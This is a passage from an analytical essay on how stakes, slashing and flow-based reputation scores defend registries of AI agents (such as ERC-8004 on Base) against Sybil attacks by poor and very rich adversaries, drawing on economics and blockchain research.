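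The attacker also expects to lose $23.83 to slashing, which brings the cost of each fake identity to $25. An honest agent gives up that much in a little over five years, even if the registry never slashes it by mistake.

### How much an honest agent can afford

On Base, agents with recorded payments had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74 over at most 14 weeks. The table shows what an honest agent would have given up in 14 weeks and in a year at each minimum stake worked out earlier.

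| What the registry does | Minimum stake | Forgone in 14 weeks | Forgone in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half, slashes half, cancels the gain | $48 | $0.64 | $2.38 |
| Catches half, slashes half | $95 | $1.28 | $4.77 |
| Cancels the gain half the time, never slashes | $1,014 | $13.61 | $50.69 |
| Only locks the stake | $2,028 | $27.22 | $101.39 |

With a minimum stake of $95, the median agent would have given up more than it took in, even with no other expenses. With a $48 minimum, it would have kept six cents. An agent with the mean income could have afforded $1,014 but not $2,028. The comparison is rough because many agents registered partway through the period and some of the payments may have come from their own principals.

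If an honest agent makes a profit of π a year before paying for its stake, the most it can afford to lock is:

S = π / r

The median agent takes in about $2.60 a year. If a fifth of that is profit, the agent can afford a stake of only about $10.

The minimum has to be below this limit and above the attacker's break-even point. If the registry never slashes anyone, the break-even point is g / (rT), where g is the attacker's gain per fake. A suitable stake then exists only if:

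π > g / T

Higher interest rates would let the registry set a lower minimum, but each locked dollar would cost honest agents more. The two effects cancel, so interest rates don't change how much honest agents must earn to cover the cost of their stake. With a gain of $25 per fake and a 90-day lock, they would need to make more than $101 a year. With the slashing assumed for the $95 minimum, they would need only $4.77 a year.

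This assumes that everyone pays the same for capital. A hobbyist who borrows at 20 per cent would pay $19 a year for a $95 stake. A firm with forty honest agents would have to lock up about $3,800.

### What it costs to distrust newcomers

Newcomers are at a disadvantage even without a stake, because others have good reason to distrust them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how large that disadvantage has to be when anyone can change names for free.

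In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fixed share of players, α, leaves and the same number of newcomers arrive. Players don't know in advance when they will leave. Everyone can see what each name has done, but nobody can tell a true newcomer from a cheat with a new name. Players also occasionally cheat by accident, and there are so many players that this happens in almost every round.

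If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone would cooperate. When names are free, a cheater can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. If players instead stopped cooperating with everyone as soon as anyone cheated, the first accident would end all cooperation.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes cheats in return. Nobody then wants to give up an established name. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of rounds for this to work. The average gain per player falls by:

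α / (2 − α)

With α at 0.1, the loss is 5.3 per cent. Over a lifetime, the average player loses about half the gain from one cooperative exchange. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better when the population is large and accidents are rare.

The loss is this small because established players get back half of what newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small jobs is less efficient, since nobody gains from the business they miss. Online traders of *Magic* cards had a custom much like paying dues, in which the trader without a reputation sent the first card and risked getting nothing back. A new agent could similarly deliver its work before being paid.

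If an honest job were worth five cents to each side, dues would cost the average agent less than three cents over its lifetime. A $95 stake costs far more, but it has to deter a much larger fraud. In the model, a cheat gains only as much as an honest player earns from one job, and an entry fee of about six cents would deter that.

The model also rules out Sybil rings, because players can't choose their partners. In an open registry, a fake newcomer can pay its dues to another identity with the same principal, so the principal loses nothing. Honest newcomers may never be able to pay dues if clients filter out every agent without ratings.

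### Entry fees and unequal wealth

An entry fee would let players trust newcomers from the start, because a cheater would have to pay again for each new name. If everyone valued money equally and the fees went to the other players, nothing would be wasted. But Friedman and Resnick point out that players might then stay just to collect the fees, while those who expected to leave soon wouldn't recover theirs.

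Differences in wealth cause a more serious problem. In an example where α is 0.1, a unit of money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. A cheat gains 1 and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the game and having to pay for a new name. To deter a wealthy cheat, the fee must exceed 1 / (0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. A poor player can expect to gain only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation, so that fee would keep them out. The best fee will often exclude some honest players and still fail to deter the wealthiest cheats.

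A refundable stake is easier than a fee on people who leave early, but it excludes people who can't raise the money as much as a fee does. Friedman and Resnick also note that, unlike a fee, a forfeitable bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

### When a stake makes honesty pay

Gatta and colleagues study a stake that is proportional to an agent's business and deters theft rather than faked reputations. Honest agents still bear the cost of locked capital, as they would under a minimum stake per identity.

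The earlier comparison of one period's income gave a required stake of $64 per $100 of business, if locking up money costs nothing and a thief can start again for free. In the baseline numbers, starting again costs $5 for an agent that has the best possible reputation and handles $100 per period, which lowers its required stake to $59.

The model also has a formula that counts later income when reputation hardly changes from one period to the next. In one numerical example, the same agent values a dollar next period at 90 cents today (β = 0.9), and each locked dollar costs it 3 cents per period (a = 0.03). Earning its honest fee of $6 in every period is then worth $60 today. If it steals, it gains $70, pays $5 to start again, and earns about 54 cents of honest income under the new name. That totals $65.54, so without a stake, theft is worth $5.54 more than honesty.

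Each dollar of stake costs the thief a dollar and the honest agent 3 cents per period, or 30 cents in total. It therefore reduces the advantage of stealing over honesty by 70 cents, and a stake of about $8 is enough to make honesty the better choice.

Such a small stake works only because the thief's new name is nearly worthless. If the thief could immediately fake a new reputation, it would lose no future income, and only the one-period comparison would matter. The stake would then have to be about $61, including the cost of locking it. Honest agents therefore also have to lock more money to deter theft when reputations are easy to fake.

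In general, a larger stake favours honesty when the locking cost a is less than 1 − β. Over time, each locked dollar costs an honest agent a / (1 − β), while a thief loses the whole dollar. If β is 0.95 and a is 0.025, the honest agent pays 50 cents per locked dollar. If a is 0.075, the honest agent pays $1.50, and a larger stake can make theft more tempting for an agent with a lot of business.

Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-changing case, this extra temptation never makes an honest agent switch to theft as long as the agent's fee per dollar of business exceeds the cost of locking a dollar. The affected agents still earn more by staying honest.

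A numerical solution of the full model covers combinations of 300 possible scores and 300 depths of record. The share of combinations in which cheating is the best choice generally falls as the stake rises. It is also smaller when agents care more about future income, and generally smaller when a cheater has to start under a new name instead of keeping the old one with a damaged score. The share isn't a forecast of how many agents would cheat, because real agents may be concentrated in a few of these combinations.

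In the model, a larger stake also reduces the quality of honest work. Better work attracts more customers, but each new customer raises the required stake, which makes the extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. A fixed minimum would avoid this effect because it doesn't rise with the number of customers.

They leave open what happens when the stake costs an honest agent more than it earns in fees, but suspect that raising the stake further could then encourage cheating. With a 6 per cent fee and a stake of 59 per cent of the business, the stake would exceed fee earnings only if locking up a dollar cost more than about 10 cents per period. With a fixed minimum, small agents reach that point much sooner. At $95, the median paid agent on Base would already have reached it. Honest agents would probably then leave, while those that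 planned to cheat might still find the stake worthwhile.

### The argument over a compulsory bond

In the Ethereum discussion of ERC-8004, one reply called the proposed bond "too restrictive/opinionated". The reason given in a later Ethereum forum post was that payments, verification, disputes, staking and reputation provide security only in combination. The right combination depends on what an agent does, so one bond would suit some uses and hinder others.

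One reply from supporters of stakes was Reputation Collateral, a proposal posted on the Ethereum forum that would make every agent stake tokens at registration. Independent validators would review complaints, and if most of them upheld one, part of the stake would be burned and the rest would compensate the client. This would supply the missing dispute process but impose the same process on everyone.

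AgentChain's developers described a more modular approach on the Ethereum forum, in which a stake determines who can take part and a separate system checks the work. A registry could therefore require a stake without prescribing one way to settle disputes. Another contributor to the same discussion thought ERC-8004 was right to leave enforcement to other layers. Assay Protocol, one such layer, holds stakes and payments in its own contracts and, according to its developers' post on the forum, adds a score to the shared registry after each successful job.

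A compulsory stake would also be easy to avoid. Ethereum's *Minimal Agent Registry* is a draft standard for registries that anyone can deploy. CardZero, which makes wallets for agents, has deployed its own version of the ERC-8004 registries on Base. Its developer says software written for the main registry can use CardZero's version just by changing the address. Honest agents that found a $95 stake too expensive could move to a free registry, though they would lose the benefit of a shared history.

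The case against a single compulsory bond is strong because the estimated minimums range from a few dollars to thousands, and the median agent could afford about $10. An optional stake can protect a client just as well if the client ignores ratings from anyone who hasn't staked enough, but new clients are the least likely to know they should do this.

### Interest on the stake

If the registry paid 5 per cent interest, honest agents would give up nothing. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a registry could fund the interest by investing the stakes, although the investments could lose money.

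Attackers would earn the interest too. With the slashing assumed in calculating the $95 minimum, the registry would only need to raise the minimum to $100, because slashing already provides most of the deterrence. Without slashing, no stake would be large enough, because locking up money would cost an attacker nothing.

A registry could instead pay interest only to identities that stayed for at least a year. The 90-day attacker would still forgo $1.17, but so would an honest agent that closed after 90 days. Neither version would help a newcomer who couldn't raise the stake.

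### A lower stake for a good record

Reputation Collateral would let agents earn tokens for good work and use them to reduce the stake they need for later jobs. The tokens would also be tradeable, so an attacker could buy them to lower its stake without doing any work.

An attacker could also fake the record. Suppose a registry halved the stake after 100 good ratings. Twenty fake identities could give one another the 2,000 ratings they would need for about $5.40 in gas on Base. Their expected cost would fall from $500 to about $250, but they could still bring in $500.

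Even a genuine record can be a poor reason for a discount. In the slow-changing example, theft without a stake is profitable only for agents that handle more than about 45 per cent of the maximum business. These agents have the best reputations, so the discount would go to those with the most to gain from stealing.

### Sponsors for newcomers

Under the same proposal, an established agent could lend tokens to a newcomer and lose some of them if the newcomer misbehaved. This would help honest developers who have no capital. But an attacker could build up one respectable agent and use it to sponsor a ring of fake ones. If a single $95 stake could back 20 newcomers, the attacker would lock up $95 instead of $1,906.

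The registry can prevent this by requiring the sponsor to lock a separate stake for each newcomer. All the capital is still required, but the sponsor can provide it instead of the newcomer.

Commercial sponsors would give attackers another opening if they couldn't tell them from honest customers. Suppose one customer in ten is an attacker and the registry slashes only attackers. For each $95 stake locked for 90 days, the sponsor forgoes $1.17 and expects to lose $2.38 to slashing. If it charges every customer $3.56 to cover this, an attacker gets a fake identity for that price instead of $25, and honest newcomers pay most of the difference. The low price would attract more attackers, so the sponsor would have to raise it or start checking who its customers are.

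### Different stakes for different jobs

*ERC-8004* calls for security "proportional to value at risk", and the Ethereum page gives ordering pizza and medical diagnosis as the two extremes. A registry could therefore require a small stake for cheap jobs and a larger one for valuable jobs.

If the registry set a lower minimum stake for cheap jobs, an attacker could build a reputation on those jobs and use it to win more valuable ones. With a $5 minimum, 20 fake clients would lock up only $100 in total, and only the agent they promoted would need the larger stake. To prevent this, the registry would have to ignore ratings from clients with $5 stakes when an agent applied for more valuable jobs.

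The limit also has to cover all of an agent's unfinished work, not just each job. Otherwise an agent with a $5 stake could accept a thousand $1 jobs at once, collect the money and disappear.

Lower stakes for cheap jobs would do the most to help small agents. A $1 stake costs an honest agent five cents a year, which even the median paid agent could afford. With the same detection and slashing as before, it would deter only fakes that brought in less than 26 cents, so the jobs open at that stake would have to be very small.

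## Adversaries with very large capital

If a small honest agent can afford the minimum stake, a rich attacker can afford it many times over. Douceur made the general argument in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). A system that admits anyone who passes a test of resources, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit or storing a large file, has to make the test easy enough for the weakest participant it wants to keep. An attacker with k times that participant's resources can then present k identities. Douceur treats this as a lower bound on the damage, because a badly designed test lets the attacker present even more.

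A stake is the same kind of test, with money as the resource. It sets a price for each identity but doesn't limit how many one principal can buy. At the $95 minimum from the earlier example, 10,000 identities lock up $950,000. If the registry slashes none of them, the attacker forgoes about $11,700 in returns over 90 days. Matching the 87,754 ERC-8004 entries that have a valid registration file would lock up $8.3 million and forgo about $103,000 over the same period.

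Lowering the stake to help small agents also helps the attacker. At $10, roughly what the median paid agent on Base could afford, an attacker with $950,000 can buy 95,000 identities. Sponsorship rules that let one stake back several newcomers would lower the price per identity further.

Douceur concluded that resource tests work only if, among other things, all participants have nearly the same resources and the system tests every identity at once. He thought neither condition was realistic in a large system. Stakes can come close to meeting the second condition, because the same dollar can't back two identities at once, but they don't address unequal resources.

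### What wealth changes

A rich attacker can put up the whole sum at once, but this alone doesn't make an attack worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, a fake identity brings in $25 and costs its owner about as much in forgone returns and slashing. If the stake is slightly above the break-even level, each fake loses money and buying 10,000 multiplies the loss, so an attacker who wants a profit has no reason to do it.

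That calculation covers only the ring sizes the registry considered, and some gains appear only at a scale that small attackers can't reach. Suppose 10,000 fakes could dominate the search results for translation and bring in $1 million, or $100 each. With the same slashing, the stake would have to be about $381. A registry that had considered only rings of 20 would have set it at $95.

Capital also costs less for the rich, which matters most when locking it up is the attacker's only cost. Without slashing, the minimum stake was $2,028. Locking up that amount for 90 days costs $25 for someone who could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year, $10 for a government that gives up only 2 per cent, and $100 for a hobbyist who borrows at 20 per cent. The stake would have to be about $5,069 to cost the government $25.

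Slashing removes most of this advantage. If the registry catches half the fakes and takes half of each $95 stake, the government can expect to lose $24.22 per fake and the hobbyist $28.43. The dollar amounts are close, although the loss matters less to the government.

An attacker whose goal lies outside the registry is much harder to deter. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) includes the designers of a competing protocol and an unfriendly nation-state among a blockchain's possible attackers. The operator of a rival registry might want to make every score on the list worthless so that clients leave. A company might want to control most of the agents in one line of work. An intelligence service might run translation agents to read what customers send them. Those agents could do good work, earn genuine ratings and give nobody a reason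 to complain, and their fees might cover the cost of the stakes.

The break-even condition compares the cost of a fake with the money it brings in from customers, so it leaves out these goals. Suppose control of 10,000 identities is worth $10 million to a government, or $1,000 per identity. With the same slashing, the stake would have to be about $3,812. The registry has no way to find out what the identities are worth to the government, and even if it did, it would have to demand the same stake from honest agents.

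Sabotage can also be profitable in itself. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, points out that someone could bet against a cryptocurrency and then attack it. In April 2024, outstanding Bitcoin futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange were worth about $9 billion, which gives an idea of how large such bets could be. A registry that took stakes in its own traded token would be open to the same attack on a smaller scale.

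In their threat analysis for AGNT2, Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the economic protection weakens against an adversary with "state-actor-scale capital", which leaves anomaly detection as the last line of defence. They describe the design's protection as economic and statistical deterrence, not a cryptographic guarantee. They don't say how much capital an attacker would need to overcome it, and nobody can work that out until they set a minimum stake. Elsewhere, they say that stakes and a required history make large-scale reputation farming "economically prohibitive". At best, that is true for attackers who have little money or need to make a profit.

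### A higher price for each extra identity

A registry could try to require a larger stake for each identity that the same owner adds, such as $95 for the first, $190 for the second, $285 for the third and so on. Ten thousand identities would then lock up about $4.75 billion, a large sum even for a government, instead of $950,000 at a flat $95 each.

But the registry records addresses, not their owners, so an attacker can create 10,000 new wallets, register an agent from each as if it were a different person's first, and lock up $95 for every one. A firm that openly registered its forty agents would face the higher prices and have to lock up $77,900 instead of $3,800.

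Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, analyse the same difficulty for nodes, the computers that maintain a blockchain. They define a Sybil cost as how much more one participant pays to run several nodes than several participants would pay in total to run one each. A flat stake doesn't impose a Sybil cost, because 10,000 identities lock up $950,000 whether they belong to one person or to 10,000. Kwon and colleagues reject a puzzle for each newcomer for the same reason. To impose a Sybil cost, a system would have to make the price of a node depend on whether its owner already runs another.

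If one person's 10,000 wallets are indistinguishable from the wallets of 10,000 people, any rule based only on the registry's own data must charge both the same. An organisation that checked real identities could tell them apart, but the registry would then depend on that organisation. Kwon and colleagues knew of no permissionless blockchain that had solved this problem without such an organisation, but they did not prove that it was impossible. A few of the major cryptocurrencies they analysed in 2018 had a partial Sybil cost, but an owner of several nodes could avoid it by pretending that the nodes belonged to different people.

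They also look for a way to reward nodes, without a Sybil cost, that gives owners no reason to split their resources among several nodes or to merge with other owners. If every node is to earn something, only a reward proportional to resources achieves both, and it tends to preserve the inequality that participants start with. In one calculation, a participant who starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest one's resources has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever becoming equal to them. Real gaps can be wider. In one Bitcoin mining pool, the weakest miner had less than a hundred-millionth of the strongest miner's computing power.

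A registry could instead raise the price for everyone as the number of identities grew, without needing to know who owned each one. Kwon and colleagues consider a similar rule, in which rewards shrink as the number of nodes increases, and find that participants respond by pooling their resources in fewer nodes. Small agent operators could likewise share one identity to save on stakes. A rating would then describe a group of agents, and a client wouldn't know which of them it was hiring.

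### Counting money instead of identities

Another approach is to weight each rating by the stake behind it, so that having more identities doesn't automatically bring more influence. Let w(s) be the weight of an identity with stake s. An owner who divides a total of X equally among K identities has an influence of:

K × w(X / K)

The table shows how much influence an owner with $950,000 has under four weights. One honest agent with a $95 stake has an influence of 1.

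| Weight of an identity | All $950,000 in one identity | Split among 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, ln(1 + s) | 3 | 10,000 |
| Square root of s | 100 | 10,000 |
| Proportional to s | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square of s | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

The logarithm and the square root are concave, so each extra dollar adds less weight than the one before. A designer who chooses one of them to limit the influence of the rich will succeed only if the rich keep their money in one identity. Splitting the money across many identities multiplies the owner's total weight by 100 under the square root and by more than 3,000 under the logarithm.

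With a linear weight, splitting capital across agents doesn't change the owner's influence. With a convex weight such as the square, each extra dollar adds more than the one before, so splitting reduces the owner's influence. But under the square, an owner who puts 10,000 times the minimum stake behind one agent has as much influence as 100 million agents with the minimum stake. No choice of w can hold this owner's influence below that of 10,000 such agents, because the owner can always split the capital among that many.

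Kleros, a blockchain service that settles disputes with jurors, uses the linear rule. It selects jurors in proportion to their stakes, so splitting a fixed stake doesn't increase an owner's total chance of selection, as the agent-economy survey *SoK* notes. A rich owner still has a lot of influence. If a registry drew three reviewers independently this way, an owner with a third of all the stake would get at least two seats 26 per cent of the time. An owner with two thirds would do so 74 per cent of the time and could usually block any penalty that needed the reviewers' approval.

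In *FairWave*, Mujaddiq (2026) tries to combine the advantages of convex and concave weights for blockchain validators. The weight that determines which validator leads a round is supposed to be convex, so that splitting a stake among several identities brings no advantage. Rewards use a separate formula based on the square root of the stake, so that the lead of large stakeholders grows more slowly. In simulations, owners did best with a single identity. The Gini coefficient of rewards, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.14, compared with 0.49 under a purely proportional rule.

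The selection formula may not be as convex as Mujaddiq intends. It multiplies a performance score by the square of a stake factor, but that factor is a square root, so its square is only proportional to the stake. Splitting a stake among several identities therefore hurts an owner only if it lowers the performance score. FairWave also caps each validator's stake at ten times the minimum, so an owner with more money than that has to split it among several identities to use it all.

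Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, let the designer choose how much an owner's wealth counts. In a stake pool, many token holders back one leader, who runs the computers. A leader with low costs could otherwise run many pools with almost no money of their own. In the proposed scheme, the reward for a pool of the intended size is proportional to:

σ + αλ

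Here σ is the pool's total stake, λ is the leader's part of it, and α determines how much the leader's part counts. Suppose each pool holds 1 per cent of all the stake and α is 0.5. If the leader owns half of one pool, the expression equals 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25. If the leader spreads the same stake over five pools, the expression equals 1.05 for each. Those five pools are less attractive to backers, who may move to pools whose leaders have more of their own money at stake.

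A leader who wants five competitive pools may therefore need about five times as much money as a leader who wants one. Brünjes and colleagues call a cost proportional to the number of identities "arguably the best one can hope for" when participants are anonymous. Raising α makes each extra pool more expensive to sustain, but it also favours rich leaders over poorer ones who could do the work more cheaply.

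### Slashing an owner with many stakes

Slashing costs an attacker far more than locking does, but an owner with many identities can limit how much is at risk. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* studies this problem in restaking, where an owner uses the same stake as security for several services. In its example, an attacker has 200 ether and needs 100 for an attack. The attacker would lose all 200 with a single identity, but can keep 100 safe by splitting the money between two identities and attacking with only one. The owner of 10,000 fake agents could similarly use 100 of them for each fraud, risking only $9,500 at a time.

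The paper compares two slashing rules. The first takes from each attacking identity only the part of its stake without which the attack would have failed. Under this rule, an adversary gains nothing by holding some identities back, but it can reduce its penalty by attacking with several at once. The second rule takes the same fraction of stake from every attacking identity, so the adversary gains nothing by dividing its stake among attacking identities, but it sometimes gains by holding some identities back.

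The paper proves that no slashing rule can prevent both tactics in general. The equal-fraction rule prevents both when there is a single service and profits are shared in proportion to the stakes used, so the conflict arises when stakes cover several services. A registry could avoid the conflict by refusing stakes that also secure something else.

A very large attacker might prevent slashing altogether. On a blockchain, a penalty takes effect only after validators include it in a block and finalise that block. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, show that a large enough coalition of validators can break the rules and keep the resulting penalties off the ledger. Larger stakes don't help in that case, because nobody can collect them.

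Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their model as idealised and add that slashing may still be useful against careless validators. The coalition has to be larger than one that could only create conflicting records. People outside the system could still act against the coalition, for example through a court or by agreeing to continue from a different copy of the ledger.

Budish and colleagues calculate how large an attacker can be before a blockchain can no longer punish it without harming honest participants. In systems like Ethereum, validators with at least two thirds of the stake must sign a block to finalise it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both, and their signatures identify them. Suppose an attacker holds 60 per cent of the stake and loses the third that signed both blocks. It then has about 27 of the remaining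 67 percentage points, or 40 per cent, so honest validators can outvote it. An attacker who started with two thirds would still have half of the remaining stake and could block the penalty.

This protection works only if honest validators stay active and their messages arrive within a known time. Owners must also be unable to withdraw their stake before the validators have dealt with the attack, which is one reason for long unbonding periods. If message delays have no known limit, even an attacker with a third of the stake may be able to sell it before anyone notices.

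An attacker with more than a third of the stake can also stop Ethereum from finalising transactions by going silent. Budish calculates that this would cost 0.09 per cent of the honest validators' total stake for one day and 4.68 per cent for a week. The penalties start low because a silent validator may simply have lost its connection.

How much this matters to an agent registry depends on its ledger. Chung and Liu-Zhang put the total stake on Ethereum at roughly a hundred billion dollars, so nobody would take over Ethereum to save stakes of $95 each. A registry on its own small ledger would be more vulnerable. If honest validators had staked $1 million in total, an outsider could reach two thirds of the new total by staking $2 million.

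### Running costs and lost capital

A rich attacker is deterred by how much money it would lose rather than how much it must have. Budish distinguishes the running cost of an attack, such as electricity, rented equipment and the forgone return on a stake, from the one-off loss of the attacker's capital. He compares this to protecting a bank. A bank that relies only on guards needs enough of them at every moment to outweigh whatever a robber could take, but it needs far fewer if robbers also face the police and prison.

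Budish calculates that protecting Bitcoin against a $100 billion attack would cost about 2.5 times the world's annual output every year if attackers bore only running costs. If they also lost their specialised equipment, or it became worthless, the cost would fall by a factor of about 2,500, to just over $100 billion a year.

An attacker registering the 10,000 fake agents would stake $950,000 and forgo $11,700 in returns on that money. If confiscation were certain, the attacker would lose the stakes themselves, making the attack about 81 times as expensive. A government could still afford it, and the cost would still rise only in proportion to the number of identities.

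Budish considers how an attacker might lose its capital. The attack could destroy the currency's value, but this would also hurt honest holders and might be what a saboteur wanted. The blockchain could confiscate the stake, but the largest attackers can prevent that. A court could impose fines or prison sentences, but blockchains like Bitcoin were supposed to work without the law.

An agent registry has less reason to avoid the law, since many of its users are companies that already depend on contracts and courts. Legal penalties can also exceed the stake, so they might deter someone for whom $950,000 is a small sum. One court system can deter many frauds, while a stake deters fraud only by the identity it backs. But courts can only punish a principal they can identify, and a government that runs fake agents abroad may have little to fear from foreign courts.

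### Are large deposits easy to spot?

One reply in favour of stakes is that large deposits are visible, slow to assemble and exposed to loss. Budish makes part of this argument himself, noting that a stake, unlike computing power, stays on the public ledger for a set time, where everyone can see it and the protocol may be able to confiscate it.

In an agent registry, a large attacker's deposit looks like many small ones. Someone who registered 10,000 fakes over 90 days would add about 111 a day. The three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied averaged about 1,700 registrations a day, so the fakes would have been hard to notice. A $95 stake would probably discourage many of the usual registrations, making the attacker's 111 a day stand out more.

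An attacker who needs a large share of a scarce token needs time to buy it, because heavy buying pushes up the price. Time is much less of an obstacle if the registry accepts stablecoins, since $950,000 is a small sum in that market.

The expected loss again depends on whether the registry can link the identities. This example keeps the earlier 5 per cent chance of catching each fake and assumes the registry slashes half of the $95 stake behind each identity it punishes. An owner of 10,000 fakes then expects to lose about $23,750 if the registry can punish only the fakes it catches, or about $475,000 if one detection exposes the whole ring.

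The owner can reduce this loss by keeping the fakes in separate groups. With 1,000 groups of ten that the registry can't connect, the expected loss falls to about $191,000. But each group needs its own source of funds and pattern of behaviour, which takes work as well as money. An intelligence service whose agents serve their customers honestly may face little risk of slashing, unless the registry also forbids undisclosed common ownership and can prove when it occurs.

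## Defences that do not depend on the attacker's budget

A stake makes each fake identity more expensive, but a rich attacker can still pay it. Clients can instead score agents so that even 10,000 extra identities give an attacker little advantage.

### Copying the network

Many reputation scores, such as the mean of all ratings or the number of distinct customers, treat all identities alike. An agent's score then depends only on the pattern of links around it, so swapping the names of two agents swaps their scores and changes nothing else. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that no useful score of this kind can resist Sybil attacks.

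An attacker could copy every agent and reviewer in a registry and have the copies record the same jobs and ratings with one another. The registry would then contain two identical networks with no links between them, and the attacker's copy of the best translator would have exactly the same score as the original.

Without a stake, repeating all 122,798 ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected on Base would cost about $330 in gas. A $95 stake for every reviewer and rated agent would lock up about $3 million, but the attacker would forgo only about $37,000 in returns over 90 days. A real attacker would need to copy only a small part of the network.

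A buyer can defend against a copied network by measuring scores from agents it already trusts, such as those it has dealt with before. Nobody in the original network has a link to the copy, so every agent in the copy scores zero. To raise those scores, the attacker has to win the trust of a real participant.

A trusted starting point isn't enough by itself to stop fake identities. PageRank scores a node by how often someone following links at random would land on it, and a personalised version restarts the walk from the buyer. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the personalised version that needs only one fake identity. The attacker and the fake link to each other so heavily that a walker who reaches either of them keeps moving back and forth between the two, which raises their scores.

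### Maximum flow

Maximum flow avoids that problem. It treats trust as water in pipes, where each link can carry only a limited amount. Suppose the limits are:

| Link | Limit |
|---|---|
| Buyer to agent A | $10 |
| Buyer to agent B | $5 |
| Agent A to translator | $4 |
| Agent B to translator | $8 |

The route through A can carry $4, because its second link is narrower. The route through B can carry $5. The translator's score is the total, $9.

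Suppose the translator is dishonest, creates 100 fakes and gives each a link with a limit of $1,000. None of the fakes can score more than $9, because everything that reaches them must pass through the link from A to the translator or the link from the buyer to B. A set of links that separates two parts of a network is called a cut, and the largest possible flow between the two parts equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Adding more fakes or links behind the cut does not increase its capacity.

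But Stannat and colleagues point out that the fakes can still benefit as a group. Each of the 100 fakes scores up to $9, so a buyer who treated their scores as separate limits could entrust them with a total of up to $900.

### Counting only the money that leaves the ring

*Anduin*, by researchers at Circle (the issuer of USDC), uses flow to rank providers that a buyer hasn't tried yet. The system needs only the public record of x402 payments, not ratings or deposits. It starts from the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at which other providers those customers pay.

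For example, a buyer has paid a transcription service $4. A second customer has paid $8 to that service and $8 to a translator, and a third has paid $1 to each. The basic version of the rating gives the translator 4, because the buyer's $4 limits the whole flow. Another version applies the $4 limit to the second and third customers separately and gives 4 + 1 = 5. An amplified version pools their two limits, so the second customer can use the $3 that the third leaves unused, and gives 7 + 1 = 8.

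An attacker who wants to promote a translator needs fake customers. Their payments to the translator cost the attacker only the transaction fee, since the attacker keeps the money. But a fake customer counts only if it has also paid a provider that the buyer uses, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. In all three versions, a provider with only fake customers provably can't score more than the attacker has paid to outsiders, whether through one wallet or 10,000.

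The researchers tested the ratings on 90 days of payments ending in June 2026. Their sample was 813 buyers who, in the following 30 days, paid an established provider for the first time. They checked how often each method had ranked that provider first, out of about 381 candidates on average. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to promote one provider to all 813 buyers.

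| Rating method | Ranked the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow, basic | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Flow, separate limits | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Flow, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

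The amplified version predicts almost as well as counting shared customers and costs about 23 times as much to manipulate. The attacker is also certain to lose this money. With a stake, it would have to lock up about $670,000 for 90 days to forgo $8,259 in returns at 5 per cent a year.

Rich attackers can still pay, and so can many poor ones. First place with all 813 buyers costs 20 per cent of the $41,331 they had spent between them. First place with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291. An attacker who kept that buyer's business would recover the $291 with a profit of 2.3 per cent on the buyer's spending.

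Even these cost estimates may be too high. The calculation treats payments to outsiders as a pure loss, but the attacker receives a service in return and might have wanted it anyway. The same payments can also help promote several of the attacker's providers at once, because each fake customer can pay all of them for little more than the fees. The bound applies to each provider's score separately, so an attacker could fill the top ten places for not much more than it costs to take first place.

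The proof also assumes that the buyer doesn't already pay any provider the attacker controls. If such a provider has sold the buyer $10 worth of useful work, fakes can pay it instead of an outsider, and the attacker keeps the money. In the basic version, the buyer's own $10 caps everything that flows through that provider. In the other two versions, each extra fake can raise that cap by as much as $10 for about three cents in fees, so the number of identities matters again.

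The basic version is therefore the safest. It also caps every score at what the buyer has spent, however rich the attacker is. But that cap leaves many providers tied, so the basic version predicts badly.

Counting the days on which a customer paid, instead of the dollars, gave the best predictions, with 25.5 per cent in first place. However, the two versions that predict well would count 100 fakes paying on the same day as 100 days, so a rich attacker could still buy a higher count, even though money can't make time pass faster.

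A new buyer has made no payments and so has no starting point. The suggested remedy is to begin with a curated list of providers, after which one payment is enough to produce a first set of ratings. A new provider stays unrated until a customer who also uses one of the buyer's providers tries it. The test also provides little evidence about occasional users, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the data paid anyone in the following 30 days.

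A flow score can replace the minimum stake for ranking providers, because an identity that has paid no outsider adds nothing to the score, even if it has a deposit. The score can't stop a highly ranked provider from keeping a client's money, and it treats a dissatisfied customer's payment the same as any other. A client with more at risk would still want a task bond.

### A shared limit on losses

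*AgentValve* uses flow to limit how much honest agents can lose. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust to others, and a smart contract allows a payment only if paths of trust from the buyer to the provider can carry the full amount. The contract then reserves that amount along those paths until the job is settled.

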